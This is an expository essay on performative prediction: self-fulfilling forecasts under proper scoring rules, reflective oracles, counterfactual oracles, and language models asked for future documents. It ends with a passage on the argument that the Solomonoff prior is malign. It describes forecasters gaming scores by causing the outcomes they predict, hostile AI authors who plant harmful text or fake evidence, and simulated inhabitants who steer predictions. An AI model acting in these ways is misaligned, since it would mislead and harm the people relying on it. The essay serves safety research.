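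*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) uses computer science to revisit the question of the 1954 papers. It constructs predictors that shape the data but whose forecasts are still computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning that no efficient test can tell the two apart. It then examines whether such predictors are valuable. The bank example suggests a reason to doubt that they are, because a system that causes ninety runs in a hundred passes the same tests as one that causes ten.

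### What a scoring rule rewards

Someone who pays for forecasts usually wants to reward honesty. A scoring rule assigns a score to each combination of forecast and outcome, and it is strictly proper if a forecaster maximises the expected score only by reporting their actual beliefs. Log loss with its sign reversed is strictly proper. So is the quadratic score, which is twice the probability given to the outcome that occurred, minus the sum of the squares of all the announced probabilities.

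Strict propriety guarantees honesty only if the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956 that neither the forecaster nor the person who commissions the forecast is assumed to be able to influence the event.

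The accident example shows what goes wrong without the assumption. Announcing the fixed point, 0.6, gives the forecaster an expected quadratic score of 0.52. If the forecaster announces 0.575 instead, people take slightly less care and the probability of an accident rises to 0.6125. The forecast is now too low by almost four percentage points, but the expected score rises to 0.5225 because the new probability is further from 50%, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Until the announcement reaches 0.575, each reduction adds more to the score through predictability than it takes away through inaccuracy.

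The incentive can be much stronger when there are several fixed points. In the bank example, Oesterheld and colleagues use the function

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

Announcing either fixed point, 10 or 90 per cent, earns the same score, but announcing that a run is certain earns a higher score than any other announcement. A forecaster who cared only about this score, and had no wish to harm the bank, would announce its collapse and thereby cause it in about 19 cases out of 20.

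Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this problem doesn't depend on the quadratic rule. For every strictly proper scoring rule and every probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function that has that probability as its only fixed point, but under which another announcement has a higher expected score. This holds even for worlds where a change in the announcement always causes a smaller change in the outcome's probability. The problem is also common. If the reaction function f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability is zero that the best announcement is a fixed point, unless that announcement gives some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

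The best announcement can be more inaccurate when the forecast has more influence on the world. For the quadratic score, the error is at most the steepest slope of f times the distance between the announcement and a forecast that treats all outcomes as equally likely. In the accident example this bound is 0.5 × 0.075, or 0.0375, which is exactly the forecaster's error. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random linear worlds with five possible outcomes. The average distance between the best announcement and the true probabilities was 0.100, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. Errors of this size are too large to ignore, but these are toy worlds, some of which respond strongly to forecasts, so we can infer little from the figure about how much a real forecaster would distort its predictions.

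A better scoring rule helps only in a limited case. With two outcomes and a known ceiling on the slope of f, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that keep the error as small as one likes. But these rules must make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. To keep the error below one percentage point when the slope can be as high as 1, their rule penalizes a small misreport near ⅔ about 130,000 times as heavily as the same misreport near ½. With three outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Even with two outcomes, where the forecaster reports something very close to a fixed point, the rule makes the forecaster prefer either the highest or the lowest fixed point.

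Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that a simple class of scoring rules removes the incentive to manipulate in a model of yes-or-no forecasts that allows for audits. Oesterheld and colleagues note that he considers only particular forms of the reaction function, whereas their impossibility result covers more than two outcomes and assumes only a limit on that function's slope.

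Their preferred remedy is to change what the forecaster optimises. Starting from a report p, the forecaster holds the probabilities of the outcomes fixed at f(p), finds the report that scores best against them, and repeats the process with the new report. If the reports settle down, they must settle on a fixed point, since the best report for fixed probabilities is those probabilities. Prediction markets behave similarly when each trader is too small to move the price much. Nobody in these arrangements chooses the fixed point to raise a score. It still depends on something, such as the initial forecast, but Oesterheld and colleagues think that an AI system used only to answer questions could be safer if incidental factors like this determined the fixed point.

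### Reflective oracles

When a world contains many reasoners instead of a single forecaster, each may need to predict others that are also predicting it. If two programs do this by running each other's code, neither finishes. If one reasoner tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to differ, no pair of definite predictions is correct. The reasoners need a fixed point for all of their predictions at once.

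Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, showed that one always exists. Their machines are programs that can toss coins and can put questions to an oracle, O. A question consists of a machine M and a rational number p, and it asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself consult the same oracle. For every machine that is sure to halt with an output of 0 or 1, a reflective oracle satisfies two conditions:

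- if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) = 1 with certainty;
- if M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) = 0 with certainty.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return 0 or 1 at random, with whatever odds consistency requires. Separate calls are independent, even for the same question.

A contrarian machine M queries the oracle on whether M is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. In symbols, M outputs 1 − O(M, ½). If M outputs 1 with probability greater than ½, the oracle returns 1 with certainty, so M always outputs 0, which is a contradiction. If M outputs 1 with probability less than ½, the oracle returns 0, so M always outputs 1, which is also a contradiction. M must therefore output 1 with probability exactly ½. This requires the oracle's answer to be a fair coin toss, and with such an answer both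 conditions hold.

The probabilities need not be equal. Suppose the machine queries the oracle about whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.9, then outputs the opposite of the answer. By the same reasoning, it outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.9, so the oracle returns 0 with probability 0.9.

A program can use the oracle to learn the probabilities of any other machine's outputs by asking whether a probability is above ½, then ¼ or ¾, and narrowing the range with each answer. This gives embedded programs something close to the informed predictor's knowledge of the law. But a program can never establish that a probability is exactly p, because the oracle's answers may be random when it is asked about p itself. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this gap prevents a contradiction.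 The contrarian box in the previous section could defeat every forecast because it read the announced number itself.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to rules that assign a set of permitted values to each point. The contrarian device requires this extension because its f jumps at ½, so the graph never meets the line f(p) = p. If we allow f(½) to be any number from 0 to 1, a vertical segment fills the gap in the graph and crosses that line at ½. Kakutani's theorem guarantees such a crossing whenever the set of permitted values is never empty, the set contains everything between any two of its members, and limits of permitted values are also permitted.

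Fallenstein and colleagues apply this to an infinite table of numbers between 0 and 1. The table lists the probability that the oracle returns 1 for each question and the probability that each machine outputs 1. They then define how to revise such a table.

The revised entry for a question about M and p is 1 if the table's entry for M is above p, and 0 if it is below p. If the two are equal, the revised entry can be any number from 0 to 1. The revised entry for a machine comes from looking one step ahead in its program. If the machine tosses a coin, its revised entry is the average of the entries for the two machines that the toss could lead to. If it calls the oracle, the revised entry is also an average, weighted by the table's probability for each answer. If it has halted, the revised entry is its output.

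These rules meet the conditions of an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, so some table is a permitted revision of itself. In that table, the entries for machines match what the machines would do with this oracle, and the entries for questions satisfy the two conditions of a reflective oracle.

The argument gives no way to find the table, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) provides a search procedure. At stage k, the procedure assigns rough answers to the first k questions, runs the machines for k steps, and discards any assignment that already violates the conditions. If no assignment at the next stage fits, it backtracks. At any given precision, each answer changes only finitely many times, so the procedure converges to a reflective oracle, although nobody can tell at any given moment whether an answer has settled.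 Mathematicians call such an object limit-computable. A reflective oracle is weaker than an oracle for the halting problem, because its random answers remove too much information for a program to use them to determine whether every other program halts.

The theorem also does not determine which fixed point occurs. Consider a conformist machine, which queries a reflective oracle on whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. It can output 1 with probability 0, ½ or 1, the same three values as in the S-shaped example, and a reflective oracle exists for each. Fallenstein and colleagues prove a general version of this for games. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player would gain by changing only their own. If all players use the oracle to choose their best actions, they play a Nash equilibrium,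 and for every Nash equilibrium some reflective oracle leads them to it. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all players know, and the theory takes that selection as given.

### Agents whose hypotheses include agents like themselves

M's guarantee does not cover a world that contains a copy of M, because such a world is not computable. The same difficulty arises for any Bayesian agent that has to be more powerful than the worlds it considers. Game theorists call it the grain of truth problem, after a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. They showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another, and approach a Nash equilibrium, if each player's beliefs give some weight to the strategies the others use. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that also includes the best strategies for players who believe the others' strategies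 come from that class.

It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain the best responses to their own members. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Leike and colleagues consider the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and defect from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the opponent is using, the best response is also in the class. If one adds tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response may lie outside the class.

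Leike and colleagues found a much larger class, consisting of all environments that a coin-tossing machine with a reflective oracle can generate. They weight these environments by description length, as Solomonoff did, and average them. A machine with the same oracle can compute this average, so the average itself belongs to the class. If some machines never halt, the oracle assigns their missing probability to the possible outputs, in the same way for every machine that queries it. An agent can also choose its best action by querying the oracle about which of two actions has the higher expected value, so the class can also represent the agent's own behaviour. A world that contains several such agents is therefore among each agent's hypotheses, and the dominance inequality applies to it.

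This removes the obstacle Soares described, where a bounded predictor gives probability zero to any world large enough to contain it. But the world must then contain the oracle too, or at least something that serves the same function.

An agent can have the truth among its hypotheses and still make bad decisions. Leike and colleagues describe two agents who play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The first wins if the pennies match, and the second wins if they differ. The first agent repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The second agent wins only a third of the rounds, though it could win every round by playing the opposite of the first agent's pattern. But its prior gives high probability to worlds in which any departure from its habit leads to zero reward forever, so it never experiments and never learns that it could do better. The first agent has a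 similar prior and stays with its pattern too. Agents can avoid this by using Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current weight and acting for a while as if it were true. They then explore enough to learn, and the probability that each is playing an almost optimal response to the others converges to 1.

In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, repaired and extended this work. They acknowledge that the 2016 paper focused on unknown games and did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game. They supply that proof and extend reflective oracles from yes-or-no outputs to any finite set of symbols. They also construct an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour, for which predicting its own actions is the same kind of problem as predicting anyone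 else's.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) bases its theory on self-prediction. Each agent considers hypotheses about complete universes that include the agent itself, and it predicts its own actions as well as its observations. With a reflective oracle, the true universe can be among these hypotheses, and the agents learn to predict it.

The agents of Fallenstein and colleagues use causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by the effects it causes and treats the other players' choices as given. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent defects. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues have joint beliefs about themselves and the rest of the universe, so their own choice can be evidence about what a similar agent will do. An agent that expects its copy to choose as it does will cooperate, because mutual cooperation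 is better for it than mutual defection. Meulemans and colleagues show that a prior based on description length encourages such beliefs, since a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

They prove that the agents converge to what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent responds almost optimally to its own beliefs, including those about how its choices correlate with other agents' choices. The equilibrium is only subjective because an agent learns from what actually happens, so it can keep a mistaken belief about what would follow from an action it never takes.

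### Whether a message can pass through a reflective oracle

Reflective oracles matter for steered hypotheses too. If the inhabitants of a modelled world want to influence a predictor's user, they have to work out what the predictor will do, but its forecast depends partly on what they do. If everyone involved has the same reflective oracle, all the predictions can be consistent. Theorists disagree about whether the inhabitants could then convey any information.

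Sceptics expect the inhabitants' message to be noise. They compare the inhabitants to a person who sees the future and then acts to prevent it. As with the contrarian machine, the only consistent prediction is then a random one, so the message would consist of random bits. If the inhabitants instead do whatever the oracle predicts, there are many fixed points, and the theory doesn't determine which one the oracle selects. On this view, the oracle can give informative predictions only about behaviour that doesn't depend on its answers, and the inhabitants' message does depend on them.

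The reply is that noise is a feature of special games such as rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium gives every option the same probability. Suppose the inhabitants have 2^100 possible actions and only two are fixed points. Someone who thought all the actions equally likely was missing 100 bits of information. Learning that the action is one of the two leaves one bit of uncertainty, so the oracle has conveyed 99 bits.

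A prediction can be informative even when the outcome depends on it. In the accident example, the announcement affects the outcome, but the only announcement that stays true once made is 60 per cent, which is informative. Similarly, many games have a single equilibrium in which every player's action is certain, even though each player's best action depends on what the others do. At least one sceptic has conceded this point about games, but still thinks a model in which messages get through would probably need very unrealistic assumptions.

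The count of 99 bits measures how far the oracle narrows down the inhabitants' action, but it does not show that they can send the message they want, because the oracle still chooses between the two fixed points. The inhabitants lose nothing if the two actions differ only in some irrelevant detail, but if they differ in the one bit that the predictor's user will act on, that bit is still random or arbitrary even though 99 bits have arrived. Nobody has yet built a formal model of the inhabitants' situation that would show which case is typical, even leaving aside how well a computable world could approximate the oracle.

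## Copying an answer from the future

A predictor can output text as well as numbers. If it can predict what somebody will write after long thought, its user can read the conclusion before anyone has done the thinking.

### The person in the sealed room

Jessica Taylor describes such a case in *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them*. Users give an inductor bits from a sensor and ask it to predict the next ones. A person in a sealed room will produce those next bits after thinking for a year, and the users will then feed them to the inductor like any other data. Because the users have the inductor's prediction on the first day, they can act on the result of the year's thought right away. Taylor notes that this is a good demonstration but probably not the best way to use an inductor.

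The kind of access determines who does the thinking. If the predictor reads the actual future, the person in the room does the thinking over the coming year, and the predictor copies the text. If the predictor runs the world's program, it computes the person's year of thought step by step, before the real person has begun. If the world is random, an informed predictor can give only the probability of each possible text. Its user can draw a text at random according to those probabilities and get something the person might well have written, which is nearly as useful as the real text if most of the likely texts contain the right answer.

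The seal on the room keeps the prediction from influencing the person. The person writes the same text whatever the predictor outputs, so only one prediction can be correct. The users must also carry out the plan. If they read the answer on the first day and send the person home, nobody will write the bits, and a predictor with access to the actual future will have nothing to copy.

### A proof from 2050

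Nobody can seal off the whole world for decades. Suppose that in 2026 some mathematicians ask a predictor what proof of an open conjecture a certain journal will publish in 2050.

If the output goes into a safe until 2050, the mathematicians have to find the proof themselves. One of them eventually does, the journal prints it, and the text in the safe matches the published proof. That text contained 24 years of other people's work from the day it went into the safe, although nobody could use it.

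If the mathematicians read the output in 2026, they have no reason to look for another proof, and in 2050 the journal prints the same text. The prediction is correct only because the journal copied it. Any text that readers would accept and reprint would have been equally correct, and each is a fixed point in the sense of the previous section.

These texts may include a valid proof, a proof with an error that nobody notices, or an argument that ends the search by persuading readers that the conjecture can't be settled. A text that readers reject is not consistent, because they would go back to work and the journal would print something else.

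This requirement can leave the choice of text almost entirely open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the text is 10,000 bits long and the readers are so careful that they accept only one possible text in a trillion, or about one in 2^40. About 2^9,960 texts would still come true if the predictor announced them. The readers' care provides only 40 bits of selection, so something other than accuracy has to determine the remaining 9,960 bits.

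There may also be no consistent text. If the editor always prints the prediction with an added sentence thanking the predictor, the printed text will be longer than the prediction.

### Theorems that nobody thought of

The same puzzle arises in the physics of time travel. Some solutions of Einstein's equations contain closed timelike curves, which are paths through spacetime that lead back into their own past. Deutsch (1991), in *Quantum mechanics near closed timelike lines*, imagines a traveller who goes back along such a path and shows a mathematician the proof of an important theorem. The mathematician publishes the proof and is credited as the first to prove the theorem. But the traveller had learned the proof from that publication, so nobody came up with it.

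This story contains no contradiction, but Deutsch considers it a more serious problem than the grandfather paradox. In classical physics, a contradiction merely rules out some initial conditions, and the world has to start in one particular way anyway. The proof that nobody wrote violates what he calls the evolutionary principle, which holds that knowledge comes into existence only through evolutionary processes. He counts rational thought as one of them.

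Deutsch's solution uses quantum mechanics, which allows the information on the loop to be a probabilistic mixture of several values. When more than one mixture is consistent, he proposes that the one with the greatest entropy, and so the least information, occurs. Under this rule, all 2^9,960 acceptable texts of the journal are equally likely. The loop then creates no knowledge, but its output is also useless to the mathematicians.

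The rule can't help if only one value is consistent. In Deutsch's worst case, a function f on n-bit numbers has a single fixed point, and someone who starts at a certain number and keeps applying f passes through every other number before reaching it. The loop has to carry the fixed point, although nobody has searched for it. Here Deutsch appeals to noise. Suppose that on each trip into the past there is a small probability ε that a random number replaces the one on the loop. With N = 2^n possible numbers, the loop delivers the fixed point with probability

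(1 − (1 − ε)^N) / (εN).

If ε is one in a million, a 20-bit answer arrives about 62 per cent of the time, but a 100-bit answer arrives less than once in 10^24 attempts.

The same kind of noise has a very different effect on the journal. Readers would almost certainly reject a random text and write their own proof, which they would accept if it came back to them. Solving Deutsch's equation gives the readers' own proof a probability close to 1 and all the other acceptable texts together a probability of about one in a trillion. So a small physical detail of the channel can determine whether the loop carries arbitrary text or human work. Noise that changes only a few letters would be much less effective, because most slightly altered versions of a bad but persuasive text are probably just as persuasive.

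*Treating Time Travel Quantum Mechanically* (2014) traces the puzzle to the number of consistent solutions. The same loop could produce a theorem that settles one famous question about computation, a theorem that settles another, or nonsense. If only one solution is consistent, the loop's construction and input determine the information, so on this definition Deutsch's worst case is not an information paradox. The paper acknowledges that other physicists define the term more broadly. But it matters to someone asking a question whether the question determines the answer or something else does.

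Baumeler and Tselentis (2020) show in *Equivalence of Grandfather and Information Antinomy Under Intervention* that having too many solutions and having none are equivalent problems once people on the loop can choose how to act. If they can act so that several histories are consistent, they can also act so that none is. For example, an editor who can reprint whatever the predictor supplies can also change it.

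*What makes a causal loop consistent?* (Dourdent, Leitherer et al., 2026) therefore requires exactly one consistent history for every way the people involved might independently respond. When there is only one person, this condition allows only messages that don't depend on what the person does. Suppose the person would receive message x if they do a, but a different message if they do b. They can then decide to do b if x arrives and a if anything else does. No history is consistent with that plan, because x would lead to b, which requires a different message, and any other message would lead to a, which requires x.

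With more people, some mutual dependence is possible. Dourdent and colleagues discuss a process in which three parties each send one bit and receive one. The first receives a 1 only if the third sends 1 and the second sends 0, and the same rule applies to the others in rotation. What each party receives depends on what the others send, yet every set of responses leads to exactly one history. There is no such guarantee for a single user who reads a prediction and reacts to it.

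### What a consistent loop can compute

Readers could also choose their reaction so that only useful answers are consistent. *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) describes a machine that receives its own output from the future. The aim is to find a number that passes some quick test, such as a code that opens a lock. If the number that arrives passes, the machine sends it back unchanged. Otherwise it sends back the next number, or zero if the number that arrived was the largest. Any number that fails the test is inconsistent, because the machine would have sent a different one. So the machine must receive a solution, even if there are too many candidates for anyone to try. Aaronson and Watrous compare this to someone from the present travelling back to dictate Shakespeare's plays to him.

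If no number passes the test, no single number is consistent. Following Deutsch, Aaronson and Watrous allow the loop to carry a probability distribution over numbers, and a consistent distribution always exists. In this case, it gives every number the same probability, so the machine receives a random number. That number fails the test, which shows that no solution exists.

They prove that consistent loops would let a computer quickly solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Here "quickly" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and "reasonable" means the same for memory. One such problem is deciding whether White can force a win at Go within n² moves on an n-by-n board.

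One half of the proof turns a long computation with a yes-or-no result into a loop. The loop carries a snapshot of the computation and one extra bit. The machine advances the snapshot by one step or, if the computation has already ended, sets the extra bit to the result and returns to the first snapshot. A wrong extra bit can't persist, because the machine would correct it at the end and never change it back. In the only consistent distribution, every snapshot from start to end is equally likely and the extra bit is always correct, so the machine can read the final result after performing only one step.

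For the other half, an ordinary computer simulates the loop by applying the machine's step so many times that it must have reached a repeating cycle. This can take an extremely long time, but it needs only enough memory for the current state and a counter. Quantum computers have no advantage over classical ones when both have such loops.

Consistency can lead to the answer here because the machine changes every candidate that fails. The mathematicians could imitate this by having a computer check the predicted proof and committing the journal to print the next string in alphabetical order if the check fails. Then, if a valid proof of the right length exists, only valid proofs are consistent. However, this works only for questions whose answers a machine can check. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which studies language models as predictors, points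 out that a machine can check almost none of the outputs people might want from a powerful AI system. It adds that any checking mechanism will probably have weaknesses, especially if a person eventually reads the output.

### Asking about the future in which nobody reads the answer

For other questions, the user can ask what the future text would be if nobody ever read the prediction. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) turn this into a design called the counterfactual oracle. Here "oracle" means an AI system that can act only by answering questions, unlike the reflective oracle, which is a mathematical device.

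After the oracle answers, a random mechanism occasionally triggers an erasure event, in which no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the true outcome and uses a proper scoring rule to set the oracle's reward. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets no reward and the users switch it off before they read the answer.

Let F be the quantity in question, o the oracle's answer and E the erasure event. The reward is S(F, o) if E happens and zero otherwise, where S is the scoring rule. The oracle can increase its expected reward only by giving an answer that scores better when E happens. Nobody reads o in those cases, so o does not affect F. This removes the problem with scoring rules in the previous section, which came from the answer's influence on F, and the best answer is the expected value of F given E. The probability of an erasure multiplies the expected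 reward of every answer by the same factor, so a small probability doesn't change which answer is best.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two linked copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first.

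With this design, the mathematicians get the proof that the journal would print in 2050 if nobody had read the oracle's answer. The whole world serves as the sealed room, because people in that future have to find the proof themselves.

The answer describes a world in which nobody reads it, so it can be wrong once people do. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody read a prediction, the profits ran from 25 for the first company down to zero for the last. When people did read it, the profit became 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The network's error fell to zero in the unread cases but not in the others. For a company that would have earned 6 if nobody read the prediction, the network correctly learned to predict 6, but the company earned 7.8 once people read it. Only a prediction of 10.5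 would have remained correct after people read it.

A prediction that turns out to be false may be what the user wants. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes the warnings will turn out false because people act on them. An investor who wants to know next year's actual profit needs an accurate prediction.

Learning from erasure events is also slow. If one answer in a hundred is erased and the oracle needs a thousand graded answers, the users must ask 100,000 questions. For a proof from 2050, they must also wait 24 years for each grade. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the world model that the system uses for planning. An informed predictor could do something similar without any training, because it can calculate from the law what would happen after an erasure. A predictor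 that only reads the actual future can't do this, because unless an erasure really happens, people in that future have seen the answer.

The questions must be ones that will still get answered after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Likewise, if the mathematicians would give up on the conjecture after an erasure, the best prediction is that the journal will print no proof.

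After an erasure, users may be tempted to ask a second oracle the same question, which would defeat the purpose of the erasure. If they do, and each oracle's answer is erased one time in a hundred, people will read the second answer in 99 per cent of the cases where the first is erased. In those cases, the first oracle is predicting a world where people have read an oracle's answer.

An answer that no person sees can still influence the world if the automatic grader is vulnerable to manipulation. Hubinger and colleagues consider a related plan, in which people commit to ignoring a predictor's output if a random number generator produces a certain number, then ask the predictor about the case in which it does. They are pessimistic, because other predictors may work out what the ignored output would have been, and people may read those predictors' output instead. The predictor may also conclude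 that somebody has tampered with the generator. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the user would probably have to ask about a world without powerful AI systems.

### Authors who expect to be copied

Even if the predictor's output can't influence the future text, the future author may know that earlier predictors copy such texts. A hostile author could then write for readers in the past. For example, a text that seems to prove a theorem or solve an engineering problem could contain advice that harms whoever follows it.

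Hostile authors may be a danger even if they are rare. The user asks for a document from the future that fits a description, rather than a random one, and hostile authors may be much more likely than others to produce it because they have worked out what people will ask for.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hostile authors exist in 1 per cent of possible futures and always produce a document that fits the request, while honest authors in the other futures do so only once in a hundred. Out of 10,000 futures, 100 contain hostile authors, who produce 100 matching documents. The other 9,900 futures produce 99 honest ones, so hostile authors wrote about half of the matching documents.

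The result depends heavily on how difficult the request is for honest authors. All the figures in this table are invented too.

| How often honest authors produce a match | Honest matches | Hostile matches | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 future in 10 | 990 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 future in 100 | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 future in 10,000 | about 1 | 100 | 99% |

An ambitious request is therefore riskier than a modest one. Adding details to the description helps only if honest authors are more likely than hostile ones to satisfy them, but a capable hostile author can satisfy almost any detail that appears in a document.

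With the figures in the middle row, a predictor that samples from the possible futures would return a hostile text in about half of all attempts. A predictor that reads the one actual future usually finds no matching document. But when it does find one, a user who accepts these figures should assign the same 50 per cent probability that its author is hostile.

The calculation counts each future once. If the predictor instead picks at random from all matching documents, an author can increase its share by publishing many copies. With a thousand copies in each hostile future, the middle row would contain 100,000 hostile documents and 99 honest ones.

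Reading the document can make the problem worse. Suppose following a hostile document raises the share of futures with hostile authors from 1 per cent to 50 per cent. Hostile authors then write about 99 per cent of the matching documents across the resulting futures, so following the document helps make it a good prediction. A counterfactual oracle would prevent this feedback but not the original selection, because hostile authors can also exist in futures where nobody read the document.

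An author's motive for doing this is less clear. An author in 2050 can't change what people read in its own past. It has a reason to write for them only if it cares about worlds in which a predictor copies its text, even if its own world is not one of them, or if it suspects that it exists only as part of a prediction. Hubinger and colleagues accept that many hostile AI systems might not care about fooling past readers, but argue that the danger exists as long as some would and the predictor predicts that they would. Even the predictor's best guess at such an author's manipulative text could be dangerous enough. Authors in other simple worlds, discussed in the next section, could use the same strategy without being part of anyone's future.

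### Language models asked for future documents

Hubinger and colleagues discussed these problems in early 2023 with language models in mind. Developers first train such a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, mostly from the internet. The model then continues a prompt with what would probably follow if the prompt had appeared in that collection. The researchers considered asking a model for the AI safety research that an online forum would contain in 2050, in the hope of getting decades of human work early.

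The models of the time probably could not do this. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to write as if it were the present, even when the prompt gave a future date. When Hubinger and colleagues gave one version of it newspaper excerpts dated after 2022, it often classified them as inauthentic, although it had classified the same excerpts as authentic when they had earlier dates. The results were erratic, and it might classify an article as inauthentic when dated 2050 but authentic when dated 2100. The researchers suggested that developers could get real predictions by training on texts in chronological order, or by labelling every training text with its date and web address.

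They were more worried about whose writing the model would predict. They had GPT-3.5 write an article on the future of AI, and when they asked it to predict the author, it predicted an AI writer. They noted that extra training may have encouraged this, but they expected the problem to grow. In 1990 great human players probably produced any exceptionally strong game of chess, while by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, a request for unusually good research could lead a model to predict an AI author, possibly a hostile one.

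If the model concludes that it is the author, it faces the same ambiguity as the journal, because whatever it writes next is a correct prediction of what it writes next. Hubinger and colleagues thought developers would have to solve this problem anyway, since a model that had it would be useless. They saw no similar commercial pressure to solve the problem of hostile authors.

One proposal was to describe a future in which powerful AI systems are unlikely, for example because a natural disaster has destroyed chip factories or a nuclear war has set civilization back. But a hostile system that already exists could fake the evidence for any such description. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model assigns a probability of one in a thousand to such a system existing now and one in ten thousand to the events in the prompt. If the system would certainly fake evidence of those events,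 the odds are ten to one that it wrote the document. Asking only about the past would reduce this problem, since such a system is less likely to have existed then, but the model could still infer something about later events from its own existence.

Breaking a large request into several smaller ones makes each prompt more plausible. But if every request has an independent chance p of returning a hostile text, the user can expect one after about 1/p requests. The user also can't safely include one answer in the next prompt, because a world in which years of research suddenly appear is even less likely than the one in the original request.

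The proposals also share the limitation that predicting a future is dangerous if hostile AI systems are likely to exist in it. So unless the user can steer the model away from such systems, the method works only when the future was already going to go well.

Johannes Treutlein, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on the analysis of scoring rules described in the previous section, which appeared later in 2023. Developers have increasingly trained language models to act as assistants and agents instead of continuing documents. Hubinger and colleagues had left open whether such training merely selects which documents a model predicts or turns it into something other than a predictor. They wrote that none of their methods for making the model safe would apply in the second case.

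## How the inhabitants of a modelled world could detect and steer a predictor

A hostile author in 2050 lives in the user's own future, but M includes every program, even those that run worlds with no connection to the user's. In *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016), Paul Christiano argued that reasoners in some of these worlds would learn to control M's predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) works through the argument with examples.

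### From a short program to a false prediction

Suppose engineers feed the bits from a camera to M and base an important decision on its forecasts. The direct hypothesis is a program that runs our universe and finds the camera's data in it. The laws of physics may be short, but the program must also specify which planet the camera is on, which device there it is, and how it turns light into bits. In a review published with Xu's essay, Vanessa Kosoy calls these instructions "bridge rules" because they connect a world to the predictor's observations. Christiano thinks they account for nearly all of the direct hypothesis's description length, so a program that finds the same bits another way might be shorter.

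His alternative relies on the fact that very short programs can run whole worlds. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, each cell of a grid is live or dead, and a simple rule about its neighbours determines its next state. Ten live cells are enough to start a pattern that grows forever. Christiano guesses that a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes, needs only two to four internal states to run a world where life could arise. M doesn't penalise long running times, so the program can run long enough for intelligent life to evolve, spread and gain control of most of its world.

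The inhabitants eventually complete their physics and describe their world in many formal languages. Most of the descriptions are ungainly, but one is remarkably short. In Christiano's illustration, it is a Turing machine with 22 states. From simulating other civilisations, the inhabitants also know that perhaps one in a million uses Turing machines to define induction. Any predictor of this kind gives their world a comparatively large weight, and they know that what they do would affect its forecasts. None of this proves that anyone is using such a predictor.

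Next, the inhabitants consider where a program might read bits from their world, and choose places where they can write. They simulate other worlds to find people who use M for important decisions, and work out what data those people feed to it. If they write the camera's bits in the right place, then one of the programs in M runs their world, reads that place and predicts the camera correctly. This program contains only the inhabitants' physics, the starting state of their world and the output channel. It doesn't contain the camera's location, because the inhabitants calculate that within the simulation, and M doesn't penalize programs for the amount of computation they do.

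At first, the steered hypothesis agrees with the direct hypothesis on every bit, so the data don't change the odds between them. The inhabitants wait for a decision they care about. Suppose the engineers will start a new machine unless M predicts that a warning light in front of the camera will come on. Inhabitants who want the machine to run can write bits that show the light staying off. If the light does come on, M discards their hypothesis, but the machine is already running.

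Xu argues that a program that copies the camera for a million bits and then deviates doesn't need an explicit instruction to deviate, which would make it longer than one that simply keeps copying. The deviation follows from the inhabitants' plan, and their plan follows from their physics. But if few civilisations would make such a plan, the program needs extra bits to specify one that would. If one in a thousand would, this takes about 10 bits.

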